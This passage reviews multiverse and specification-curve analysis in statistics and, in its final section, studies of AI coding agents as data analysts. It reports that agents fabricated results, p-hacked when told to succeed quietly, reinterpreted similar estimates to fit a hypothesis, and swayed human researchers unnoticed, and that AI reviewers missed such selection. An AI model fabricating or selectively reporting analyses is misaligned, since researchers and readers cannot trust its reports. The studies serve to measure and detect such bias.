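Redundant specifications can reverse the apparent result. In an invented study, three outlier rules and two other forks with two options each make 12 specifications. The claim holds in the four that drop values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean and fails in the other eight. The researcher would have to report that a third of the specifications support the claim.

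Suppose the researcher replaces the favourable rule with four rules that set the cut-off at 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 standard deviations. These four rules drop nearly the same people and give nearly the same results. The set now has six outlier rules and 24 specifications, 16 of which support the claim.

| | Original set | Padded set |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 12 | 24 |
| Supporting the claim | 4 (33%) | 16 (67%) |
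| Median estimate, if supporting ones give 0.30 and the rest 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Range of estimates | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.30 |

The researcher has hidden nothing, the data haven't changed, and a reviewer might accept any of the 24 specifications on its own. Someone trying to discredit the claim could just as easily split the unfavourable rules. Padding can also happen by accident, when an analyst thinks of many more versions of one option than of another.

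For this reason, Short and colleagues warn against treating the frequency of a result in the set as the probability that it is true. They recommend measuring and reporting how similar the processed datasets are, so that readers can tell agreement between different methods from agreement between near-copies. A simpler safeguard is to break the results down by option. In the padded set, a reader would see that the claim holds under one kind of outlier rule and fails under the other two, however many versions of each the researcher ran. Researchers still need to check for padding even when they test the whole set jointly.

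A teaching example in *The multiverse of universes* (Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle, 2024) shows how quickly a set can grow without becoming more informative. The paper reanalyses a survey of 657 Japanese adults to see whether a change in people's sense of purpose predicts their general health. There are two options for outliers, two for standardising the variables and two for the type of regression, and each of six covariates can be included or excluded, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2⁶ = 512 specifications.

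But standardising a variable only changes its units. In these regressions it doesn't change the p-value for sense of purpose, so half the set repeats the other half. Because the duplicates are spread evenly, they don't change the percentage of significant results, but they make the analysis look twice as thorough. The choice of covariates multiplies the set by another 64, and one of the covariates is the person's health at the start of the study. Including it changes the question from who is healthier later to who is healthier later among people who started equally healthy. With one fixed list of covariates and no duplicates, the 512 specifications shrink to four.

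### Who should draw up the list

Götz and colleagues chose their options themselves, as most researchers do. This is quick, and the people who ran a study often know its data best. But researchers can overlook an option, or leave out one they suspect would weaken the result. Götz and colleagues stress that a multiverse analysis needs good theory and can't replace it.

Another approach is to use options that other researchers have published, as Steegen and colleagues did. This bases the set on what researchers actually do and makes it harder to invent options to suit a conclusion. But methods sections often omit steps, and a common practice can still be a bad one. Short and colleagues add that publication bias can affect the list. If journals prefer significant results, options that tend to produce them may be overrepresented in the literature.

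A third approach is to ask many experts. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*, tried this on a question about language. People recognise the word "dog" faster after seeing "cat" than after an unrelated word, and the size of this gain varies between word pairs. The question was whether pairs with large gains in English also have large gains in German.

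Heyman and colleagues collected options from 34 papers and a survey of researchers. The survey gave 64 usable responses after they discarded three that came from AI chatbots. Both sources were needed, because some options that experts later endorsed appeared only in the papers and others only in the survey. Together, the papers and survey produced 18 forks with between 2 and 25 options each, or about 1.7 billion specifications. The team then asked 56 of the researchers to judge every option and kept those that a majority thought appropriate, which cut the set to 11,520 specifications.

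The team ran those 11,520 specifications with the steps in two different orders, and the correlation between the languages ranged from .27 to .31. The team also ran the single specification each expert preferred, and the 53 usable ones gave a wider range, from .20 to .33. Heyman and colleagues attribute part of the difference to one step, a statistical test for removing people with unusual patterns of response times. Some experts preferred this step, but most did not endorse it, so the larger set did not include it.

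A majority vote removes eccentric options, but it can also hide a real disagreement among experts, and the minority may be right. The effect was positive and significant either way, which is reassuring, though with data from 8,808 people, exclusion rules were probably unlikely to make much difference. The organisers also had discretion in how they grouped the suggestions, turned verbal descriptions into code and set the threshold for the vote. The project took about 15 months, which is too long for most studies, although AI agents can now draft a list of options much faster.

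Short and colleagues recommend first collecting every specification that a researcher could defend on its own, and then deciding, based on the study's purpose, whether to narrow the set to those that are equivalent. In a memory test, for instance, some researchers score the share of correct answers and others use a score that corrects for a person's tendency to say "yes". Both are common, but they measure different things. A study of why published memory results disagree should include both scores, because the difference in scoring may explain the disagreement. A study of whether a drug improves people's ability to tell old items from new ones should use only the corrected score.

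Researchers can also check the options against their own data, for example by requiring a minimum reliability. Short and colleagues warn against ranking options by the size of the effect they produce, because a biased measure can produce a large effect. They also advise researchers to preregister the specifications and the reasons for choosing them. Otherwise a researcher could run everything, see which options gave unwelcome results, and then decide that those options had never been defensible.

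## Plotting the results and testing them together

After running every specification, researchers have hundreds or thousands of estimates to interpret. Simonsohn and colleagues showed how to do this with a 2014 claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find the names less threatening and take fewer precautions.

Jung and colleagues analysed 92 Atlantic hurricanes, after dropping Katrina and Audrey, the two deadliest. The journal then printed four critical letters, each with a specification in which the effect disappeared. Two objected to the handling of outliers, one argued for adding another interaction to the model, and one argued for removing storm damage.

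Simonsohn and colleagues ran the alternatives in combination. *Visualizing vastness* (Krähmer and Young, 2026) counts three options for handling the deadliest storms, four for storms with extreme damage, two for the type of regression, two for measuring femininity, two for measuring damage, three for control variables and six for whether and how the effect of a name depends on the strength of the storm. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,728 specifications.

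### Reading a specification curve

A *specification curve* has two panels. The upper one shows each specification's estimate as a dot, sorted from the smallest on the left to the largest on the right. The upward slope comes from this sorting and is not a trend. The important features are where the curve starts and ends, how much of it lies above zero, and which dots are significant. Researchers usually show significance by colour.

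The lower panel is a grid with a row for each option and a column under each dot. The marks in a column show the full specification that produced the estimate, and the marks along a row show where the estimates from one option fall.

The estimates from the hurricane data range from about 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name, with a median of 1.63 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 are positive, but only 37 are significant. The columns at the far left show that a negative estimate requires an unusual combination of choices, such as leaving out the year of the storm, using the logarithm of damage and running an ordinary linear regression. Someone arguing that masculine names are deadlier could cite two dozen specifications, but the plot would show how unusual they are.

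A reader can find the fork that matters most by comparing the rows within each fork. If the marks for one option cluster to the left and those for another cluster to the right, that choice changes the estimate. If both rows look evenly filled, the choice makes little difference on average. A researcher can measure this effect by pairing specifications that differ only in that choice and averaging the differences between their estimates.

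The grid stops being readable at about 200 to 300 specifications, according to Krähmer and Young. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore plotted only the 50 lowest hurricane estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. Krähmer and Young object that this exaggerates the extremes, because it shows every estimate in the tails and only 12% of those in between. Sampling purely at random can understate the extremes. When Krähmer and Young drew 150 specifications from a simulated set of 1,024, the largest estimate in the sample was 8, compared with 10 in the full set.

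Their alternative, the *multiverse plot*, replaces the row of dots with a smooth curve showing how common each size of estimate is. Below it, they divide the estimates into bins and shade each option by how often it occurs in each bin, so the plot works for millions of specifications. They also regress the estimates on the choices behind them to get the average change from switching options. This can reveal forks that are hard to see in the plot, such as a simulated one that left no clear pattern in the shading but shifted the estimate by 1.31 on average.

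In the hurricane analysis, the choices that mattered most were how to handle the deadliest storms, which type of regression to use, and how to handle storms with extreme damage. Handling the deadliest storms differently from Jung and colleagues raised the estimate by an average of 1.37 to 1.93 deaths, while departing from their other two choices lowered it by an average of 0.89 to 1.78. Whether femininity was measured as a rating or a male/female label made little difference.

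An average can still hide the effect of a fork when that effect depends on another fork, as with the choice between stock and flow measures of immigration. Repeating the comparison within each option of the other major forks is safer. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots specification curves from analyses run by AI agents and keeps the grid readable by marking only the three forks that most often overturned a published result.

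### The joint test, step by step

The hurricane curve is hard to interpret by eye, since nearly all the estimates point the same way and almost none is significant. A *joint test* asks whether the results of all the specifications, taken together, are more extreme than chance would produce. Standard formulas don't help, because the specifications use the same storms and their results are not independent. Simonsohn and colleagues use the data themselves to work out what chance would produce:

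1. Choose one number to summarise the whole curve, such as the count of significant estimates that share the majority's sign.
2. Shuffle the treatment label. Here that means taking the names off the hurricanes and dealing them out again at random, while each storm keeps its own deaths, damage and year.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record the summary number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Simonsohn and colleagues did so 500 times, which means 864,000 regressions.
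5. Compute the p-value as the share of shuffled datasets whose summary number is at least as extreme as the real one.

In the shuffled data, names are unrelated to deaths, so any pattern is due to chance. The specifications still overlap as much as they did in the real data, so the test accounts for the correlation between their results without anyone having to estimate it.

The test assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is a little doubtful because hurricanes did not get a mix of male and female names until 1979.

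The real data had 37 significant estimates. Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 had at least that many, so the p-value was 425/500, or .85. If each of the 1,728 specifications has a 5% chance of a false positive, they will produce about 86 false positives on average when there is no effect, so 37 is a low count.

The joint test also works when the p-values of individual specifications are wrong. In the 2020 published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson simulated data with no effect and analysed them with five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test gave one about 5% of the time, because the regressions produced false positives just as often in the resampled data used for comparison.

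### Why 1,704 out of 1,728 is weak evidence

Specifications of the same data tend to err together. If a few deadly storms happen to have feminine names, nearly every specification will show a positive effect, or a negative one if the names are masculine. So although 1,704 heads would be almost impossible if the specifications were 1,728 independent coin flips, about 16% of the shuffled datasets were at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction (p = .156).

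If two normally distributed estimates have a correlation of .9 and there is no effect, they share a sign 86% of the time, compared with 50% if they are independent. If there are 90 such estimates and every pair has a correlation of .9, all 90 share a sign in about four out of ten datasets.

In Simonsohn and colleagues' second example, this happens even though there is a real effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names, some distinctively Black, such as Jamal and Lakisha, and others not, such as Greg and Emily. They concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer calls from employers and gained less from a better CV. Simonsohn and colleagues tested both claims with 90 specifications, combining two types of regression, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 definitions of CV quality.

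The table gives the joint test results from their 2015 working paper. Krähmer and Young report the same counts for the hurricanes, 1,704 and 37, from the 2020 article.

| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Those that are also significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine-named hurricanes kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
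| Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

The first claim about job applicants is clearly robust. None of the 500 shuffled datasets produced 85 significant results, so the p-value is below 1/500. Yet the test of signs gives p = .125, even though all 90 specifications had the same sign. Simonsohn and colleagues counted exact ties as half, and no shuffled dataset can exceed 90 out of 90, so about a quarter of them must also have been unanimous. The 15 definitions of CV quality probably contributed to this, because they matter mainly to the second claim and so are likely to make many of the 90 specifications near-duplicates for the first.

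The second claim is much weaker, with a p-value of .162. The 13 significant results are 14% of the total, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the specifications are not independent. If they had been, the p-value would have been below .001. Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported that a better CV brought a significant gain for the other names but not for Black names, without testing the difference between the two gains. Simonsohn and colleagues found that this difference was not significant in either of the original specifications.

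### When nobody assigned the treatment at random

Shuffling makes sense only if chance decided who got the treatment. In a survey of screen time and well-being, heavy users differ from light users in age, income and much else. Shuffling screen time would break its links to those variables as well as to well-being, so the shuffled data would no longer resemble the real data.

The usual replacement is to remove the estimated effect and then resample. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the guide to the specr software package, describes how. For each specification *k*, the researcher multiplies the estimated effect *b*ₖ by the treatment *x*ₖ and subtracts the product from the outcome *y*ₖ to get a new outcome, *y*\*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *b*ₖ*x*ₖ. If a specification implies that each hour of screen time lowers well-being by 0.1 points, the subtraction adds back 0.1 points for every hour of a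 person's screen time, and the estimated effect becomes exactly zero.

The researcher then draws a random sample with replacement, containing as many people as the dataset, and runs every specification on that sample, each with its own new outcome. Repeating this 500 or 1,000 times shows what the curve would look like if no specification had an effect. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* uses this procedure with 500 draws.

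The subtraction works for linear models but not for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, so specr does not run the test on logistic models. An early version of the software refitted the specifications on too many rows, which made the chance curves too narrow and the p-values too small. According to the guide, anyone who used that version should recompute their results.

It also gives an example of how many significant results chance alone can produce. With 24 specifications and no effect in any of them, the number of significant results in the majority's direction ranged from 0 to 10 in the middle 95% of draws. Many readers would take 10 out of 24 (42%) as fair support for a claim.

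Researchers still mistakenly treat specifications as independent. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, a study of brain activity, ran 576 specifications per comparison and used a binomial test, which assumes independent results. By that test, 7.6% of a group of 288 specifications had to be significant to exceed chance. Specifications of the same recordings overlap heavily, so the right threshold is probably much higher.

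### What the joint test leaves open

A small joint p-value means that the results as a whole would be surprising if no specification had an effect. It does not identify the right specification, and it depends on which number is used to summarize the results. For the claim about CV quality, the median was significant and the two counts were not, so a researcher who chose among the three after seeing the results would be p-hacking. Steegen and colleagues mentioned averaging the p-values, but *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* advises against it. Two p-values of .01 average to .01 even if the effects point in opposite directions.

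The test also doesn't measure how large the effect is. The median estimate depends on which specifications are in the set and can change when somebody adds near-duplicates. The median also doesn't reflect how precise each estimate is. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, keep that information by replacing each estimate with a full probability distribution and measuring the distances between the distributions. Two specifications that both estimate two extra deaths, one precisely and one very roughly, are at the same height on a specification curve but far apart on this measure.

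Rerunning the specifications on shuffled data also won't reveal an error that they all share. Feminine storm names may differ from masculine ones in ways other than gender, and Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of storms called Adolf and Angel. If people responded to how evil a name sounds rather than to its gender, all 1,728 specifications would wrongly attribute the difference to femininity.

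The most basic objection to a joint test is that it can pool good specifications with bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated set of 1,216 specifications had a median near zero because half of them wrongly adjusted for a variable. A joint test of that median would test a number that describes neither half. Because of this concern, the developers of specr left the joint test out of their software for a long time. They added it because so many users asked, and they still warn that people could misuse it. The test makes most sense within a set of equivalent specifications.

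### Choosing one specification after seeing them all

Researchers often want to single out one specification, perhaps because it uses the best measure or gives the clearest result. If they choose it after seeing the results and report the ordinary p-value, they are p-hacking. *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) developed a correction that makes the choice legitimate.

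The method relies on each person in a dataset pulling the estimate up or down by some amount. If there is no effect, both directions are equally likely, so the researcher can flip the signs of randomly chosen people's contributions, using the same flips in every specification. After each round of flips, the researcher records the largest test statistic across all specifications. Many rounds show how large that maximum tends to be when there is no effect. A result from the original data counts as significant only if its test statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

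The correction adapts to how similar the specifications are. With 20 independent specifications, a result needs an uncorrected p-value below about .0026 to pass, but if all 20 were copies of the same analysis, .05 would be enough. The chance of even one false positive in the set stays at about 5%, whichever significant result the researcher then picks. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), the team proved that the procedure controls false positives and applied it to data on vaccine hesitancy in Italy before and after the 2020 lockdown.

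*Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends the method to data that come in clusters, such as pupils within schools. It flips the signs of whole clusters, because pupils at the same school are not independent. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of clusters grows, so researchers could not rely on it much in a study of six schools.

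These methods give more useful information than the joint test because they show which specifications have an effect. However, they correct only for looking at many results. A specification that adjusts for the wrong variable can produce a large, precise but wrong estimate that easily remains significant after the correction.

### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse analysis and are less enthusiastic about each than about the one before. The first is criticism, as in the 2016 paper on fertility and religion, which showed what else the original researchers could plausibly have reported. For this use, the set of specifications may even mix different estimands, as long as researchers might really have switched between them.

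The second is persuasion. Rohrer had used a specification curve to argue that birth order has little to do with narrow personality traits such as risk taking, and the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference for almost all the traits. This can work when the results are nearly uniform, but often it doesn't. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on teenagers' digital technology use and well-being and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Researchers could also leave out a multiverse that doesn't support their conclusion, as they can with any other robustness check.

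Rohrer and colleagues have the most doubts about the third use, which is to find out what is true when nobody knows the best way to analyse the data. They question whether the null hypothesis behind the curve's p-value matches what readers take the result to mean. Readers are also prone to what Hall and colleagues called the "illusion of probability", the belief that a result found in 80% of specifications is 80% likely to be right. Hall and colleagues proposed treating any result from a justified specification as possible, however rare. Rohrer and colleagues admit that few people find this attractive, since it seldom allows a firm conclusion. They also point out that the number of specifications can make an analysis hard to argue with, because a critic would have to find the flaws in hundreds of them separately.

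*IPMAN* (2026) describes a similar split between "estimate-centric" readings, which use the set to judge the effect, and "specification-centric" ones, which use it to learn how choices change the result. On this account, the joint test appears to contradict Steegen and colleagues' purpose for a multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that the multiverse is valuable for thinking about what an analyst could have done, as long as nobody takes it too seriously. They compare it to the textbook standard error for a proportion, which ignores measurement error and people who don't respond but is still a useful baseline.

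Krähmer and Young, though not writing in reply, make the best case for taking it more seriously. They argue that when no specification is clearly superior, a researcher who reports only one has not dealt with the uncertainty at all. Defending the hurricane finding would require good reasons for choosing the original specification and equally good reasons for rejecting the 98% that don't support the finding. Simonsohn and colleagues add that readers can judge the finding without settling the dispute between Jung and colleagues and their critics, because even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any arbitrary choice makes the effect nonsignificant.

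This is a good reply when the aim is to show that a finding is fragile, because the critic can use specifications that the original researchers would accept. Most of the 98% of specifications that were not significant still gave a positive estimate, and with about 90 storms, many of them could have missed a real effect. The analysis therefore removes the evidence that storms with feminine names are deadlier, but it doesn't prove that they aren't. Showing that a finding is robust would be harder, because even if 98% of the specifications had been significant, they could all have shared the same flaw.

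## What AI agents do when left to choose the analysis

Every specification on a curve comes from a list that somebody wrote. Researchers can also explore the alternatives by giving an AI agent the data and the question, letting it make all the choices, and repeating this many times. An *AI analyst* is an AI agent that chooses, codes, runs and reports a data analysis by itself. A group of AI analysts works like a many-analysts study, but an experimenter can vary one part of their instructions, keep everything else fixed and see how the results change.

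### Five sets of instructions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses this way, using four language models and three datasets. The first was the dataset on red cards in football. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents tested the hypothesis that this assistance makes coding tasks take longer. The third was a long series of American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Every agent received the estimand along with the hypothesis, so disagreements could not come from different readings of the question, which had caused disagreements among the red-card teams.

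In pilot runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled the published red-card finding instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and score it on 13 aspects of method. This audit is a *validity screen*, a check by people or another AI agent that removes specifications with serious methodological errors. The auditor passed 3,303 runs (67%). The failure rate depended heavily on the agent's instructions.

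| Instructions to the agent | Runs that failed the screen |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true, but be open about how strong the evidence is | 22% |
| Search for the most favourable specification that is still defensible | 53% |
| Do the same, succeed by any means, and keep quiet about the exercise | 57% |

Agents with the last set of instructions supported the hypothesis more often than agents with the first, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The programming trial, a randomised experiment, had the largest gap, even though experiments usually leave analysts fewer choices than surveys do. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap depends on how strong the underlying effect is.

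A large gap is unsurprising when one of the two groups compared was told to find support for the hypothesis. The modest difference between agents that expected the hypothesis to be false and agents that expected it to be true is more informative.

The screen caught many of the aggressive searches, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some analyses from a deliberate search therefore passed an auditor that could read every step. The auditor also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses. It failed 18% of that model's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three. That model's work may have been better, or the auditor may have favoured work that resembled its own.

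Bertran and colleagues also used the agents to test how completely one human team had described its method. They gave the agents the documented specification of a team from the red-card study and let them fill in the gaps and depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, and no undocumented choice changed the conclusion. If the estimates had varied widely, the experimenters could have traced the variation to particular missing details, such as the handling of outliers. This is an easy way to check a published methods section. However, this was a weak test because it covered only one team's analysis of a famous dataset, and the models had probably seen the red-card result in training.

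### Opinions without orders

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph describing a scientist with a strong belief, for example that immigration laws should be much tougher. They also instructed the agent to analyse the data rigorously. The paragraph contained no instruction to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

The agents worked on four questions that have divided researchers:

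- whether immigration affects support for social programmes
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

For each question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with one belief and 20 with the opposing belief, for a total of 160 runs. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds, looking at the results of each round before starting the next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications to report as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

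On immigration, the two groups of agents' estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points, reproducing 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human teams with opposing views. The dispute over the human teams makes that benchmark less reliable, but the gap between the agents does not depend on it. The agents' beliefs also shifted their results on the other three questions. Switching from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, left a similar gap on immigration, as did requiring every agent to estimate the same quantity.

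Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with public opinion. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects 0.8 points apart, a gap that had to come from their analytic choices.

The agents also differed more in apparent certainty than people did. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as statistically significant. The average Z-statistics of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader judging by statistical significance would have seen strong evidence for contradictory conclusions.

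### Exploring and selecting

An analyst's belief can affect which specifications they try and which one they report. Studies of human teams usually show only the reported results. Miao and colleagues logged everything their agents ran, so they could measure the bias in each choice separately.

The researchers measured the gap between opposing agents' average estimates in each round. The growth of this gap from round 1 to round 10 measures bias in exploration. Its further growth from round 10 to the reported estimates measures bias in selection. Suppose both sides average zero in round 1, average +0.4 and −0.4 in round 10, and report +1.0 and −1.0. Exploration then accounts for 0.8 of the final gap of 2.0, and selection for the other 1.2.

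In the actual data, the gap was close to zero in round 1 on all four questions, grew over the rounds, and grew further when the agents chose what to report. Both kinds of bias contributed substantially each time.

The logs show how exploration can drift towards a persona's view. Two agents ran nearly identical simple regressions and got similar negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration persona recorded its estimates as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for social programmes. The agent with the pro-immigration persona attributed its estimates to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for country in the next round. Either response would be reasonable from an analyst with no stake in the answer. But if an agent questions only the results its persona would dislike, over ten rounds it will accumulate results that support the persona's view.

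The agents showed the same habit when choosing how to measure immigration. Specifications tended to give negative results when they used the stock of immigrants and positive results when they used the flow. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the logged choices, the more an option favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

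Publishing everything an agent ran would therefore remove the bias in which results are reported, but not the bias in which specifications the agent chose to run. The near-zero gap in round 1 suggests that the beliefs had little effect until the agents had seen some results, which favours pipelines that fix the set of specifications before computing any estimates.

### What a reviewer can catch

A second AI model reviewed the 160 reported analyses and passed 137 (86%). The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues also recruited reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know that AI agents had produced the analyses. Three reviewers judged each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports (78%).

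The pass rates show that a reader would find little to object to in most of the reports, but they are weaker evidence that the agents' original code was right. The reviewers saw a structured summary of the outcome, sample, covariates, model and standard errors, much as a reader of a published paper would, and did not see the other 99 specifications. Another agent had also checked each analysis beforehand and repaired its standard errors where necessary.

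Automated checking has improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured what share of the errors in policy evaluation papers AI checkers could find. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, one model found 99% in a test with a single error per paper. But if an agent ran a hundred analyses and chose a sound one because of its result, even a perfect error detector would pass it, because the analysis contains no error. To detect the selection, a checker needs a log of the other analyses the agent ran.

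EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on an assessment that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. The assessment also showed that checking only the final manuscript can miss problems.

### Two coding agents, twenty runs each

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the immigration data to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, ran each agent 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original study. Claude Code produced 1,058 specifications, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Most estimates in each group were not significant. Claude Code found a significant positive effect in 3.8% of its specifications, compared with 15.8% for Codex and 19.4% for the human teams.

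Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the diversity of human methods and that Claude Code exceeds it. This is true of the number of specifications but less clearly true of their content. The researchers measured the similarity of two specifications by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in either. A typical pair scored 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both human teams and Claude Code, so Codex's specifications were much more repetitive than people's. Claude Code's specifications also included some repeats, and the largest group of identical ones had 18 members.

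An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, reports 32 choices that appeared in human specifications but in none from either agent, including the use of six Eastern European countries. Conversely, Claude Code usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in its main model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. More runs of one agent will not necessarily add the missing human choices, so a set of specifications built this way can look exhaustive and still omit what a human critic would try first.

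The experimenters then changed the prompt. One version began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates barely changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

In another version, the agents were told to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex went only from 3 to 5. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Its analyses gave much the same results as before, but it drew the opposite conclusion from them. Almost all of the bias was in selection and interpretation, so it could not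 be detected from the estimates alone.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Without the new instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. With the instruction, only 8 did. But their counts suggest that missing rules are not the whole explanation. None of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis without the instruction, while at least 6 of the 8 did with it. A rule the agent writes for itself evidently gives little protection once the agent is told to find support.

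### How much a mild hint matters

The studies disagree about whether a belief alone is enough to bias an agent. According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while a neutral or directional framing shifted the results only modestly. This finding agrees with two of the studies above and conflicts with the third.

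| Study | The hint | Specifications per run | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | The hypothesis is probably false, or is true | Up to the agent | Modest difference in support |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A sentence stating one belief, or no hint | Up to the agent (about 18 or 53 on average, without the hint) | No detectable change in estimates |
| Miao and colleagues | A paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs | 100, from which the agent reports one | 72% of the human gap |

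Much of the conflict probably comes from how long the agents searched and how the experimenters scored the search. Miao and colleagues had their agents produce 100 specifications and then choose one. In round 1 those agents showed almost no bias, which is close to what the other researchers found. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the specifications in a run, and that average cannot show which result an agent would have picked. They also compared agents with one belief to agents with none, a weaker contrast than one between two opposing beliefs. With 20 runs per group, they could have missed a moderate change in the verdicts.

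The hints also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the prompts also presented the immigration personas as approaching data analysis from their own perspective and trusting their own judgement about which findings were credible. The instructions for every round began with a reminder to recall that perspective. Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, told their enthusiastic agents to keep to sound practice.

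Miao and colleagues also found a gap with a fixed estimand, so fixing the estimand does not explain the difference. The choice of model might, because each team used different models. No team varied the length of the search and the reminders separately, so their relative importance is unknown. The results are consistent with a mild hint having little effect on a single analysis and much more on a long search that ends in a free choice. This is worrying because a researcher who keeps asking an agent to try something else is running such a search.

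An agent can also influence the researcher. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four forks, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would argue for, and the participants did not know this. They went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's random leanings alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations. More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their data and code, which would expose a leading instruction but not a leaning that came from the agent.

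### The m-value

If reviewers cannot tell from reading a result that it was selected, they could check how unusual it is among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the *m-value*, short for "multiverse value".

Let *D* be the data, *A* a specification, and *T*(*D*, *A*) the result it gives, such as a Z-statistic. Let Π be a probability distribution over specifications without major errors, which describes how likely an analyst is to choose each one. The m-value of a reported result *t*₀ is

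*m*(*t*₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀] }, with *A* drawn from Π.

The m-value is twice the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one, or twice the share with results at or above it, whichever is smaller. If 25 of 1,000 analyses give a result at or below the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 25/1,000 = 0.05. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1.

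The m-value compares a reported result with what other analyses of the same data might have produced, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might have produced on other data. Unlike a joint test, the m-value assesses one result rather than the whole set. A small m-value is not evidence for or against an effect. For example, if nearly every specification yields a large effect, a report of no effect will have a small m-value.

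If reported results are random draws from Π, their m-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. A large excess of small m-values means that the reported results were not random draws from Π.

To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents per persona analyse the data and log every specification they run.
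3. A reviewing agent removes the specifications with major errors.
4. The remaining results stand in for Π, and the researcher counts how many are at least as extreme as the reported one.

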